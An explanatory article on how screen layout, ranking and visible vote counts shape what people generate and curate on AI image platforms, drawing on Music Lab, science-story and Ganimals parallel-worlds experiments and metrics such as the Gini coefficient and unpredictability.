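# How interface layout and the visible choices of other users change what people generate and curate with AI

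## How the screen affects what users generate and curate

A generation platform is a service where people make images, video or text with an AI model, publish the results, and browse and rate what others have made. Midjourney and Ideogram, two image services, work this way in late 2026. Users generate items by writing a prompt, which is an instruction to the model. They also curate, which means that they select, name, publish, vote for or pass on items that already exist. The layout of the screen can affect both activities. Because one user's published image appears on the next user's screen, a small effect on each person can grow into a large one across the platform, or fade away.

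### One image's path through a platform

Suppose a user called Ruth types "a lighthouse in a storm" into Midjourney. Her account settings already determine a good deal about the picture. According to Midjourney's help page *Creating on Web*, one menu holds the aspect ratio, the model version and controls for stylization, weirdness and variety, and these settings apply to every prompt by default, unless she changes them. Midjourney's *Website Overview* also describes a gallery of ready-made styles that users can sort at random or by popularity, with a button that resubmits their latest prompt in the chosen style. If Ruth sorts by popularity and presses that button, other people's tastes influence the picture she generates.

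Ruth then gets four candidates, the number that Midjourney's *Getting Started Guide* gives for a single prompt. She can keep only what she sees. Having more than one candidate lets her compare them with each other as well as with the picture in her head, so the best of a mediocre set may look good enough.

Users often like none of the images they get and write another prompt. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) analyses prompts from a public Midjourney chat channel in early 2023, when users asked for an enlarged copy of any image they liked. They did so after only 25% of prompts. The researchers grouped the prompts into 107,051 threads, each a run of attempts at one picture, and tracked the wording in the 645 threads with ten or more attempts. Prompts grew longer and picked up more stock phrases such as "highly detailed". Users were partly adding details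 they had left out, but the researchers argue that they were also drifting towards wording that the model handles well. These are correlations in a scraped dataset, and the product has changed a lot since, but they suggest that a user's later prompts depend on what the screen showed after the earlier ones.

Ruth likes the third lighthouse and clicks the heart. On many services, she would then decide separately whether to publish it. Midjourney describes itself as open by default, though, and its *Keeping Your Creations Private* warns that any image a user makes can appear on the public Explore page. Hiding images requires Stealth mode, which comes only with the Pro and Mega plans. So Ruth's three rejects may also be public, and if she doesn't want strangers to see them, she may type something safer next time.

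Ranking also affects which images users see. Midjourney's Explore page has views called For You, Random, Hot and Top, and Top can be viewed by day, week or month. Ideogram's homepage opens on the newest public images, according to Ideogram's *Navigation Tabs*, and a separate Top tab orders images by likes, remixes and usage. Ruth's lighthouse would appear briefly near the top of a newest-first feed whether or not anyone liked it, but in a most-liked feed it would need likes before many people saw it, and it would be hard to get likes until they did. Position bias, the tendency to look at and choose items because of where they are on the screen, then favours images that are already ahead. The number of images that fit on the screen matters too, because a viewer who scrolls past two large pictures at a time will see fewer than one who sees sixty small ones at once.

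A platform can make already popular items more attractive to users by showing social signals, which are visible traces of what other users chose. Examples are vote counts and larger thumbnails for popular items. Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, used both on a website where visitors bred, named and voted for AI-generated hybrid animals.

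A second user, Owen, opens the feed and clicks on Ruth's lighthouse. Midjourney shows him her prompt and settings, and a shortcut copies her image and wording into his prompt. He replaces the lighthouse with an oil rig and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The result is a remix, which is a new generation that starts from another user's published item or prompt. Owen's oil rig then goes into the feed too, made with Ruth's phrasing and perhaps the style she took from the popular list.

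### Why splitting users one by one misleads

To test whether vote counts change what users generate and curate, a platform operator would normally run an A/B test, randomly assigning each user to see the counts or not and then comparing the two groups. This method assumes that each user's behavior depends only on their own version of the screen. A shared feed violates this assumption, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption.

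If half the users in a test see vote counts and vote heavily for the leading image, that image rises in the feed. The other half don't see the counts, but they browse the same feed in the same order, so they also find the image at the top, and many of them vote for it. The two groups end up behaving alike, so the test shows a small effect of vote counts even though the counts have changed the feed for everyone.

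In *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026), Min, Yang and colleagues at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, measured how far off such a test can be. They ran two simultaneous experiments on the same package of changes meant to encourage sharing, which included better video ranking and a new order of friends' icons in the sharing panel. One experiment assigned users to versions individually. The other assigned whole clusters of users who interact a lot with each other, so that friends mostly got the same version.

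| | Individual users | Clusters of connected users |
|---|---|---|
| Test group's shares that stayed inside the test group | 49.7% | 90.4% |
| Measured increase in shares | 7.8% | 26.6% |
| Measured increase in users who shared at all | 5.0% | 14.8% |

When users were split individually, about half of what the test group shared within the experiment went to people in the control group. Those people then shared more, which narrowed the difference between the groups. The true effect on Kuaishou is unknown, so the larger figure is not necessarily correct. To check the method, Min and colleagues ran 900 simulated experiments on artificial networks where they had set the true effect, and the cluster method removed 87 to 89% of the error. They built the kind of spillover they expected into the simulation, so it tests the method's logic more than the Kuaishou numbers.

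Ordinary tests can also overstate an effect. Suppose a platform gives half its creators a more eye-catching thumbnail. Those creators gain views, but they take many of them from the other half, so the test overstates the gain that would remain once everyone has the new thumbnail. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) compared individual and cluster assignment on Airbnb and found weak evidence that the size or direction of the bias depends on whether supply or demand is the scarce side of the market. An operator therefore can't just apply a standard correction.

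Clusters also help less on a generation platform than on a messaging one. On Kuaishou, the researchers wanted to contain influence between people who share with each other, and an algorithm can group those people into clusters. On a public feed, strangers can influence each other too. Ruth and Owen have never exchanged a message, but putting them in different clusters doesn't separate them if both see the same top image.

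Much of what an operator wants to know, such as whether a few images take most of the votes, is a property of the whole feed and not of any one person. If all users share one feed, there is only one value to observe and nothing to compare it with, a more basic problem that better assignment of users does not solve. Operators also can't safely infer the group result from what individuals do. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the example of auctions, where a lower starting price can lead to a higher final price. Individual behavior would suggest the opposite, because people anchor on the first price they hear, even when it is false.

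### Parallel worlds

A parallel-worlds experiment gives each group of users its own copy of the platform. Software randomly assigns each arriving user to one of several worlds, which all start with the same content. From then on, users see only the votes (and, on a generation platform, the new items) from their own world. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) introduced the design in an experiment on song downloads known as the Music Lab. The hybrid-animal website later ran sixteen worlds at once.

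Having several worlds allows two comparisons. Comparing worlds with vote counts to worlds without them shows how the counts affect the whole feed, including the feedback between users. Comparing worlds with the same screen shows how much of an item's success was luck. Salganik and Watts explain the second comparison with Harry Potter, which eight publishers turned down before it became a bestseller. To test whether the book was bound to succeed because it was what readers wanted, one would have to replay history several times from publication day. Success every time would mean that it was, while one success among several flops would mean that chance had played a large part. Parallel worlds make this kind of test possible on a small scale.

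The design needs many users because each world counts as a single observation, however many people are in it. The Music Lab had about 700 participants in each world with visible download counts, and at that size 10,000 test users would yield only fourteen data points. A world with a tenth of the users also gets roughly a tenth of the new images, so it is not quite a miniature of the full platform. *The Price of Isolation* (2026), which examines tests that separate both users and content, notes that researchers treat this double separation as the gold standard for preventing interference, but reports that it has a measurable drawback on the content side.

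### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

With separate worlds in hand, two numbers describe what happened to the votes. The first is the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality of success: how concentrated the votes are on a few items. Write $m_i$ for image $i$'s share of all votes and $S$ for the number of images. Because the shares add up to 1, the formula that Salganik and colleagues use comes down to

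$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |m_i - m_j|}{2S}$$

The measure is the sum of the absolute differences in share between every pair of images, counting each pair once, divided by the number of images.

If twenty votes are split evenly among four images, all the differences are zero and so is the Gini coefficient. If the votes fall 17, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The winner's share differs from each of the other three by 0.8. Counting in both directions gives six differences of 0.8, or 4.8 in total, and dividing by 8 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.6. That is high for four images, because the maximum for $S$ images is $1 - 1/S$, which is 0.75 here and occurs when one image gets all the votes. With 48 items the maximum is about 0.98, so Gini coefficients from feeds of very different lengths aren't directly comparable.

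The second number, unpredictability, needs at least two worlds. For each image, take the difference in its vote share between every pair of worlds and average those differences; then average over all the images. Suppose that a lighthouse wins in one world and a castle in the other:

| Image | Votes in world 1 | Votes in world 2 | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 17 | 1 | 0.8 |
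| Castle | 1 | 17 | 0.8 |
| Fox | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Teapot | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 0.4. If the lighthouse had won 17 votes in both worlds, unpredictability would be 0, but the Gini coefficient would still be 0.6 in each. A very unequal feed can therefore be perfectly predictable, as it would be if one image really were far better than the rest. Pooling the votes across worlds hides both the inequality and the unpredictability. With four worlds and a different runaway winner in each, every image collects 20 votes overall, so the pooled Gini coefficient is 0.

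Neither number would be zero in practice, even if users didn't influence each other. If twenty people in each world picked one of the four images at random, the Gini coefficient would average about 0.19 and unpredictability about 0.11. The experiments therefore need a comparison group who can't see what others chose. Salganik and colleagues had a single world of such people, so they split it randomly in half, measured the difference between the halves, and repeated this a thousand times to get a baseline.

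Comparing worlds is harder on a generation platform than with a fixed list of songs because users keep making new items. An image that Ruth makes in world 1 never exists in world 2. Epstein and colleagues therefore compared an animal's vote share only between worlds in which it had appeared. That is sensible, but it leaves out the fact that people in different worlds made different things, which may be the most interesting difference between the worlds.

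### Diversity within a world and divergence between worlds

Capturing that difference requires looking at the items themselves. Diversity is how varied the items are within one world, and divergence is how much the typical item differs between worlds. On the hybrid-animal site, visitors recorded traits such as whether an animal had eyes or lived underwater. Epstein and colleagues measured diversity by the spread of those traits among a world's animals, and divergence by the distance between the worlds' average traits. Every animal with at least one vote counted equally towards diversity, so measured diversity could stay high even if votes were concentrated on a single favourite.

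Diversity within a world and divergence between worlds can move in opposite directions. If each image is scored from 0 (photographic) to 10 (cartoonish), the gap between a world's highest and lowest scores is a crude measure of its diversity. Suppose two worlds both begin with images scored 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each has a diversity of 6, and the divergence between them is 0 because both average 5.

After a month of remixing, the images in world 1 are at 1, 2, 2 and 3, and those in world 2 are at 7, 8, 8 and 9. Diversity has fallen to 2 in each world. This fall in variety across many users' outputs is called homogenisation. Divergence has risen to 6, because users in one world have settled on photographs and users in the other on cartoons. If the images in both worlds then moved to 0, 3, 7 and 10, diversity would rise to 10 and divergence would fall back to 0.

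Pooling the images is misleading here too. After that first month, the eight images together range from 1 to 9, wider than the 2 to 8 they started with. An operator who looked only at the pooled range would report that variety had increased, even though each user's feed had narrowed.

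## Popularity counts and list position in experiments on song choice

The clearest evidence on how vote counts affect a shared list comes from experiments on songs and science stories, which predate today's AI image generators. Participants chose among items that the researchers supplied, so the results are evidence about what people curate but not about what they would have made.

### The Music Lab

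In October 2004, Salganik and colleagues opened a website where visitors could hear and download free music. They recruited most visitors through Bolt, a site popular with American teenagers, and offered 48 songs by bands that almost nobody knew. A visitor who clicked on a title heard the song, rated it from one to five stars, and decided whether to download it before returning to the menu.

Software randomly assigned 20% of visitors to an independent condition, where the menu listed only bands and song titles. It assigned 10% to each of eight parallel worlds, where the menu also showed each song's download count, which started at zero.

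The researchers ran this design twice, with 14,341 people in total. In experiment 1, the songs were in a grid of sixteen rows and three columns, in a different random order for each visitor, so a song with many downloads could be anywhere on the screen. In experiment 2, the songs were in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song came first. Visitors in the independent condition saw the same column in random order, without download counts.

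Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the results of both experiments:

| | Gini, no counts | Gini, counts | Unpredictability, no counts | Unpredictability, counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (grid, random order) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Experiment 2 (column, sorted by downloads) | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.0127 |

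Downloads were spread more unequally among songs in all sixteen worlds with counts than in the independent group of the same experiment. The unpredictability figures look small because the average song among 48 has about 0.021 of the downloads. In experiment 2, a song's share differed between two worlds by 0.0127 on average, or about 60% of the average song's share. Without counts, the difference was about a fifth of the average share.

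Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent condition. In the other worlds, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could do almost anything from very well to very badly. They suggest this is why record companies and publishers are so bad at picking hits. Even perfect knowledge of the song and the audience would not be enough to predict a hit if the outcome depends partly on who happens to arrive first.

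The outcome is much easier to predict after the first downloads. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) used the Music Lab data to develop algorithms that forecast the winning songs and their eventual shares very early in a world's run.

The jump in the Gini coefficient from 0.35 to 0.51 is harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two experiments. They recruited for each experiment from a different part of Bolt, and the proportion of women and girls rose from 36% to 74%. The independent groups had similar Gini coefficients in both experiments, so the different audience probably doesn't explain the jump. But the layout changed from a grid to a column at the same time as the leading songs moved to the top.

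Experiment 2 has a similar problem. Unlike the independent group, visitors to its eight worlds saw the counts and also saw the songs sorted by popularity. A leading song could gain from its count, its place at the top, or both. Epstein and colleagues describe position and social influence as confounded in the original Music Lab, which is true of experiment 2 but not of experiment 1, where the order was random. The rise from 0.25 to 0.35 in experiment 1 is therefore an estimate of the effect of counts alone. The researchers would have needed another set of worlds, with the songs sorted by popularity and the counts hidden, to separate the two effects in the larger rise in experiment 2.

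### False popularity

The counts in the Music Lab were true, so a high count was some evidence that a song was good. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested what happens when the counts are false. The experiment used a similar market with 12,207 participants. After real downloads had accumulated, the researchers reversed the counts in some worlds. The most popular song swapped counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on. New visitors' downloads then added to these false counts.

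For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs, which began near the bottom of the false chart, recovered in the long run. Inverting the chart also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its eventual popularity, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) describes how a better song can regain a place it has lost. Many people follow the crowd, but a substantial number ignore it and choose what they think is best. Their choices raise the better song's count, which gives later visitors a reason to choose it too. This requires a large enough gap in quality, which is missing when one middling song has displaced another.

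A creator who buys a few hundred likes on a generation platform is falsifying popularity, as Salganik and Watts did, but on a smaller scale. Their experiment suggests that this could work for an average image. It is weaker evidence of how much other users would lose, because Salganik and Watts falsified the whole chart rather than a single entry.

### Trying and keeping

Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the Music Lab data to find out which part of a visitor's decision the counts affected. In their model, a visitor first picks a song to try and then, after hearing it, decides whether to keep it, and the counts affect only the first step.

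The chance that the next song someone tries is song $i$ can be written as

$$p_i = \frac{v_i(\alpha a_i + d_i)}{\sum_j v_j(\alpha a_j + d_j)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the appeal of the song's title, measured by its share of all listens in the independent condition, $d_i$ is the song's current download count, and $v_i$ is the visibility of its position on the screen. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the weight of title appeal relative to download count. After listening, the visitor downloads the song with a fixed probability $q_i$, which differs between songs but doesn't depend on the count or the position. Each download raises $d_i$ by one for the next visitor.

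The values of $\alpha$ that best reproduced the Music Lab results were 900 for the grid and 200 for the sorted column. Suppose all 48 titles are equally appealing, and two songs are in equally visible places, but one has ten downloads and the other has none. The first song is then 1.5 times as likely to get the next click in the grid, and 3.4 times as likely in the column. A typical world ended with about 1,000 downloads, so the counts outweighed the titles after about a fifth of the downloads in the column, but only near the end in the grid. Krumme and colleagues suggest that people used the counts differently in the grid because they could see every song without scrolling.

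They also used the model to simulate experiment 2 with 100,000 listens instead of 2,500. Without counts, unpredictability fell to about 1% of its earlier value, as expected when random variation averages out. With counts, it fell only from about 0.012 to 0.008, and the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69. If the model is right, more listens don't remove the effect of chance in the early downloads.

The evidence for the second step is weaker. Krumme and colleagues point out that visitors didn't keep songs with attractive titles any more often than other songs, and conclude that social influence doesn't affect how people judge a song they have heard. But those figures come from the independent condition, where nobody saw a count. The Music Lab's totals offer a more direct check. Visitors who saw no counts downloaded 29% of the songs they played in experiment 1 and 39% in experiment 2, compared with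 30% and 40% for visitors who saw counts. If high counts persuaded people to keep songs they would otherwise have dropped, visitors who saw counts should have downloaded a clearly larger share, unless low counts put them off other songs to about the same degree.

The model's close fit to the inequality figures doesn't settle the matter either, because an earlier model also fits the Music Lab results. *Of Songs and Men*, by the physicists Borghesi and Bouchaud, models the decision as a single choice among many songs, influenced more or less strongly by what others chose.

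Still, separating the choice to try a song from the choice to download it helps explain the results with false charts. The false counts led visitors to try songs they were unlikely to download, so total downloads fell. Visitors tried the best songs less often than their quality warranted, but they often downloaded the ones they tried, which slowly rebuilt those songs' counts.

### When people try everything

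If popularity counts only affect which songs people try, they should have little effect on people who try every song. *Songs of a Future Past* (Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, 2018) reports an experiment close to this case. The 1,107 participants, nearly all university students in Italy and Albania, took part in supervised computer labs. Each had €1.98 to spend on up to two of ten old American hits, which cost €0.99 each and which almost none of the participants knew.

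The control group saw the songs in random order in two rows of five. Three other groups saw the same layout, each with one addition: download counts, star ratings, or a recommendation that popped up after the first purchase. A fifth group saw a scrolling list sorted by popularity, with three songs visible at a time.

Counts, stars and recommendations did not significantly change any song's share of the purchases. In the four groups that saw two rows, participants averaged 13 to 15 song plays each, and each of the ten songs got close to a tenth of the plays. The median Music Lab visitor had played one song out of 48. Salganik and colleagues had foreseen the problem years earlier, writing that the number of songs should probably be much larger than the number each person listens to.

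Antenore and colleagues describe the effect of social influence on market shares as essentially zero, a stronger claim than their data support. The group that saw popularity counts made about 320 purchases, and the control group made about 390. At their strict significance threshold, a song with 15% of the purchases would have had to gain or lose seven or eight percentage points for the change to be significant.

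Besides using fewer songs than the Music Lab, the experiment had participants spend a real budget with a researcher in the room, which may have made them more careful. The counts also came from the control group and never changed, so one person's purchase couldn't influence the next person and feedback couldn't build up.

Position affected purchases. In the scrolling list, the top two songs took 45% of purchases, but they were also the control group's favourites, and the list appears to have shown their counts too, so the effect of position is hard to isolate. The random layouts give clearer evidence, because the top-left slot drew up to 5% more purchases than other slots, whichever song was in it. The two-step model doesn't easily explain this, since people who had heard all ten songs had no obvious reason to favour the one in the corner.

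### Separating position from counts

Position affected which songs people tried even in the Music Lab's independent condition, where the order was random and nobody saw popularity counts. Krumme and colleagues found that visitors were more likely to try songs on the left side of the grid, and songs at the top or very end of the column.

Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, made the comparison that the Music Lab lacked, although with science stories instead of songs. They asked participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, to vote for interesting stories in a list of 100. Nobody saw how many votes a story had. One group saw the stories with the most votes first, and another saw the most recently recommended story first. The other groups saw a random order, a fixed order, or the fixed order reversed.

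In Lerman and Hogg's experiment, a story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one lower down. When votes determined the order, the list almost stopped changing after the first 50 people, and the stories that happened to be near the top by then kept collecting votes. Lerman and Hogg ran this vote-ordered version in two parallel worlds, each with its own votes. Among the most appealing quarter of the stories, they couldn't detect any relationship between a story's votes in one world and its votes in the other. Sorting by popularity can therefore make success unpredictable even when users never see the vote counts, though two worlds provide little evidence of how unpredictable.

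Putting the most recently recommended story first gave fairer results. Votes matched the stories' appeal more closely, and results were more similar across the two worlds. A single vote could lift any story to the top for a while, so attention kept shifting between stories. But people also saw more dull stories. When the list was ordered by votes, at least 40% of the first twenty stories that most participants saw were among the most appealing fifth. With the most recent recommendation first, the proportion was below 40% for most participants.

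In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (Hogg and Lerman, 2014), the same researchers added visible vote counts to two of these lists, the fixed one and the one sorted by recency. They first estimated each story's appeal and each position's visibility, using data from people who saw the stories in random order without counts. Multiplying the two gave a predicted chance that a person would vote for a given story in a given position. The researchers could then attribute any difference between these predictions and the votes in the new experiment to the counts.

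Relative to the predictions, stories with the highest counts got about twice as many votes as stories with the lowest. The ratio was about three for appeal and four for position. The claim that position matters twice as much as social influence, which Epstein and colleagues repeat, comes from these ratios.

The comparison between counts and position is uneven. Hogg and Lerman divided the range of counts into four bands and compared the top band with the bottom one. Few stories collected many votes, so of the 81,300 times a participant's list included a story with a count, the count was in the top band only 165 times and in the bottom band 76,110 times. The twofold effect therefore applies to the few stories with the most votes. For position, by contrast, the top and bottom quarters each contain 25 of the 100 places on everyone's list. The ratio for position would also change with the length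 of the list, because reaching the last of ten items takes much less scrolling than reaching the last of a hundred.

Showing popularity counts made votes more unequal in both lists, but Hogg and Lerman found no significant change in how well the parallel worlds agreed. Participants who saw counts finished about 20% sooner and, among those who opened any full stories, opened an average of 2.5, compared with 4.3 for those who saw no counts. Votes reflected the stories' appeal about as well with counts as without them.

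One of Hogg and Lerman's results conflicts with the two-step model. People who opened a story voted for it 50% of the time without counts and 66% of the time with them, and more often still if the story already had many votes. Hogg and Lerman compared the same stories with and without counts, so the increase doesn't come from people opening better stories. It could still come partly from different people opening them, since participants who saw counts were choosier about what they opened.

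The task may also explain the difference. The instructions asked participants to recommend stories they thought reported important scientific topics. Other people's votes are some evidence of importance, but they are poorer evidence of whether someone will enjoy owning a song. Hogg and Lerman distinguish between recommending something to others and choosing it for oneself. On a generation platform, liking an image is closer to recommending it and downloading it is closer to choosing it for oneself, so a visible count might affect likes more than downloads.

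### Ranking by keep rate

A vote total depends on how many people try an item and what share of them like it. If position and counts mostly affect which items people try, a platform could rank items by keep rate, the share of people opening an item who then vote for it or download it. An image that 1,000 people open and 100 vote for has more votes than one that 100 open and 30 vote for, but a lower keep rate (10% versus 30%).

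*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Van Hentenryck and colleagues, 2015) analyses what this ranking would do if people behaved as the two-step model assumes. In that model, once the counts are large enough to outweigh the effect of the titles, each item's count grows at a percentage rate proportional to its visibility multiplied by its keep rate.

Suppose the top place gets five times as much attention as a lower place, and a song with a keep rate of 0.3 has reached the top by luck while a song with a keep rate of 0.6 sits below it. The lucky song grows in proportion to 5 × 0.3, or 1.5, and the better song in proportion to 1 × 0.6, or 0.6. A chart sorted by downloads therefore keeps the worse song on top and widens its lead. A chart sorted by keep rate puts the better song on top, where it grows in proportion to 3.0 while the worse song grows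 in proportion to 0.3. Visible counts then add to the better song's lead, so the market still produces a blockbuster, but it is easier to predict which song it will be.

Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, tested the idea on 1,621 unpaid volunteers recruited through Google ads. Each volunteer saw a column of ten science stories, opened one, and chose whether to recommend it. Some also saw a bar beside each story showing its popularity relative to the most popular story. The experiment used four kinds of display, each with four parallel worlds of about 100 people.

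| Order of stories | Popularity bars | Top story's share of recommendations | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recommended first | Shown | 50% | 0.57 |
| Highest keep rate first | Shown | 35% | 0.52 |
| Highest keep rate first | Hidden | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | Hidden | 19% | 0.35 |

The two middle rows isolate the effect of the bars, because the rule for ordering the stories was the same in both. The top two rows show the effect of changing that rule while people could see the bars.

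When the most recommended story came first, each of the four worlds had a different winner. In two of them the winner was the first story anyone recommended, and both had relatively low keep rates. When people saw the bars but the stories were ordered by keep rate, the same two stories, which had similar keep rates, took first place across the four worlds. Unpredictability was significantly lower than under popularity ranking, and Abeliuk and colleagues couldn't distinguish it from the level without bars. They warn that four worlds are too few to rule out a difference, and estimate that a proper comparison with random order would need sixteen worlds for each display.

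The design also made agreement between the worlds more likely. To get steadier estimates, Abeliuk and colleagues calculated keep rates from all sixteen worlds together, so the worlds that ranked stories by keep rate all showed them in the same order at any moment. Worlds with the same story on top will tend to produce the same winner, whether or not that story is the best one. A real platform has only one world to learn from. If its history were replayed, early keep rates based on a few viewers could put a different item on top each time.

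Ranking by keep rate also works only if keep rates don't depend on counts and positions. Abeliuk and colleagues found no significant difference in any story's keep rate between the four displays or between positions on the screen. Each story had only about forty readers per display, so a single test could easily miss a real effect. But a rise as large as Hogg and Lerman's, from 50% to 66%, should have shown up for at least a few of the ten stories. The different tasks may explain why the two experiments disagree. Abeliuk's volunteers gave a yes or no on the one story they had read, while Hogg and Lerman's paid workers picked several stories from a long list.

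### Matters of taste and questions with a right answer

The Music Lab researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among visitors who couldn't see the counts, since no song was the correct choice. A winner was undeserving if the same teenagers would have ranked it lower without the counts. When a question does have a right answer, researchers can check directly whether seeing other people's choices makes a group more accurate.

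In an experiment described in MindBlog's *Social influence undermines "The Wisdom of Crowds"* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions that called for a numerical estimate, and let them revise their answers after seeing either the average of other people's answers or all of them. The estimates moved closer together and participants grew more confident, but the group as a whole didn't become more accurate.

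Less variety also makes a group's answers less useful to an outsider. Suppose five people guess 50, 80, 100, 120 and 150, and the true number is 140. Their average is 100, but an outsider can see from the spread that 140 is quite possible. After seeing each other's guesses, the five people revise theirs to 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The average is still 100, but the true number is now outside the range, and the group looks much surer than it should.

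Users of a generation platform make judgements of both taste and fact, such as whether a picture of a lighthouse is beautiful and whether a diagram of the heart has its valves in the right places. If users vote for a faulty diagram because others have, the vote count can make it look as if many people checked the diagram and found it correct.

Seeing other people's answers doesn't always hurt accuracy, though. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments, with 2,885 participants in total, in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They found that the effect depends on the combination of how people's first estimates are distributed and how much a few individuals dominate what everyone else sees.

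## An experiment with AI-generated animals and two layouts

Epstein and colleagues applied the parallel-worlds design to a website where visitors also created the items, instead of using ready-made songs or stories, and they varied the layout separately from the social signals. Their results on votes agree with the Music Lab's. They also reported that worlds with visible signals ended up with stranger and more varied animals, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

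### Breeding, naming and feeding

The website, Meet the Ganimals, used BigGAN, an image model from 2018 trained on pictures in 1,000 labelled categories. BigGAN represents each category as a list of numbers, and blending the numbers for a poodle and a pufferfish produces a picture of something in between. Visitors didn't write prompts. "Ganimal" combines "animal" with GAN, short for generative adversarial network, the type of model BigGAN is.

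*Interpolating GANs to Scaffold Autotelic Creativity* (Epstein, Boulais and colleagues, 2020) describes a site that used the 396 animal categories, which allow 78,210 pairs and about three billion combinations of two pairs. On a page called Discover 'Em, visitors looked through hybrids of two categories and could breed two of them into a new hybrid with four ancestors. The software made 30% of the two-category hybrids from recipes that the designers liked, 30% from any two categories chosen at random, and 30% from two species chosen at random. The other 10% were hybrids that visitors in the same world had already rated among the cutest, creepiest, most realistic or most memorable.

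A visitor who liked an animal could name it and rate it on those four qualities. Named animals then appeared on a page called Feed 'Em, where each click on an animal's picture "fed" it and counted as a vote. The instructions told visitors that ganimals need food to survive, and the MIT Media Lab warned on its project page that unfed animals would soon be forgotten while favoured ones would breed more often. Some visitors may therefore have fed an animal to save it rather than because they liked it.

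Epstein (2022), in *Application to the ICCC Doctoral Consortium*, recounts the story the team used to attract people. In a drowned Seattle of the future, Tara Darwin finds the lost creatures on her great-grandmother's server. Between 26 April and 26 June 2020, 10,657 people used the site. They generated 44,791 animals and bred another 8,547, but named only 743. Only 549 people voted, casting 2,370 votes. With sixteen worlds, that averages about 34 voters and 148 votes per world, far fewer than in the Music Lab.

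Epstein and colleagues had preregistered a target of 1,000 people, publicly committing to it before they collected data. Covid-19 took up much of the media attention they had hoped for, and they stopped early, before looking at the results. The shortfall also led them to change two measures and drop a test of whether the effect of signals depends on the layout.

### The list and the cloud

The experiment ran on the Feed 'Em page, where software randomly assigned each visitor to one of two layouts, with or without social signals, and then to one of four worlds for that combination. All sixteen worlds started with the same 47 animals. At any time, visitors could choose among sixty animals: the thirty with the most votes in their world and the thirty that people there had named most recently.

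The list put the animals with the most votes first, in two columns on a computer or one on a phone, so only one or two large pictures were visible at a time. The cloud showed many small pictures at once, as circles packed into a rough disc, usually with the bigger circles near the middle. In worlds with signals, visitors saw each animal's name and vote count, and its picture grew in proportion to its votes. In the other worlds, all the pictures were the same size, except that a picture grew slightly when a visitor voted for it.

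Cookies ensured that returning visitors stayed in the same world. Epstein and colleagues counted only each person's first ten votes, and only those cast within two hours of their first visit, in case someone later saw animals from another world on social media.

The experiment presented the social signals together, so it can't separate the effect of the vote count from the effect of the larger picture. A bigger picture is easier to notice and click, even for someone who doesn't know why it is bigger. Part of what Epstein and colleagues call social influence may therefore be due to some pictures being more visible.

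A more serious problem is that earlier visitors' votes affected what people saw even in the worlds without signals, which Epstein and colleagues call "independent". In the list layout, those votes determined the order of the animals, so popular animals appeared at the top, although visitors didn't know they were popular. Lerman and Hogg's experiment showed that this kind of ordering alone can make success unpredictable. In both layouts, votes also determined which animals filled half of the sixty places.

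The experiment therefore compares popularity ranking plus visible signals with popularity ranking alone. The total effect of other people's choices would probably have been larger if the baseline had been a list in random order. The independent cloud came closer to real independence because its pictures were all the same size and votes were scattered across the whole screen.

### Who got the votes

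Epstein and colleagues analysed most outcomes with a simple model that starts from the independent list, adds one amount if signals are visible, and adds another if the layout is a cloud. For the Gini coefficient, the starting value was 0.623, signals added 0.077, and the cloud added 0.066. Adding up the amounts gives a predicted value for each combination:

| | Gini coefficient | Unpredictability | Votes per person |
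|---|---|---|---|
| List, no signals | 0.623 | 0.016 | 3.21 |
| List, signals | 0.700 | 0.026 | 3.95 |
| Cloud, no signals | 0.689 | 0.017 | 4.53 |
| Cloud, signals | 0.766 | 0.027 | 5.27 |

The effect of signals on inequality is the experiment's best-supported result. The researchers preregistered the test, which gave a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if signals had no effect) of 0.002. They also shuffled the worlds' labels 10,000 times, and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced an effect as strong as the real one.

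The effect of the cloud was also significant (p = 0.005) but less robust. It was no longer significant when the researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared vote shares. They suggest that this is because the index depends on the number of animals in a world.

The cloud without signals was more unequal than the list that put popular animals first, and the reason is unclear. Epstein and colleagues point out that the packing put top-voted animals near the centre, where visitors then clicked on them, but this applies only to the cloud with signals. They also suggest that animals with conventionally appealing features can easily grab attention when many animals are visible at once. The small pictures might also have favoured these animals, because a face is easier to recognise at that size than an unusual fin. The list and the cloud differed in picture size,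 the number of pictures visible and the amount of scrolling, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the different sizes make the layouts hard to compare, and recommend holding size and number constant in future.

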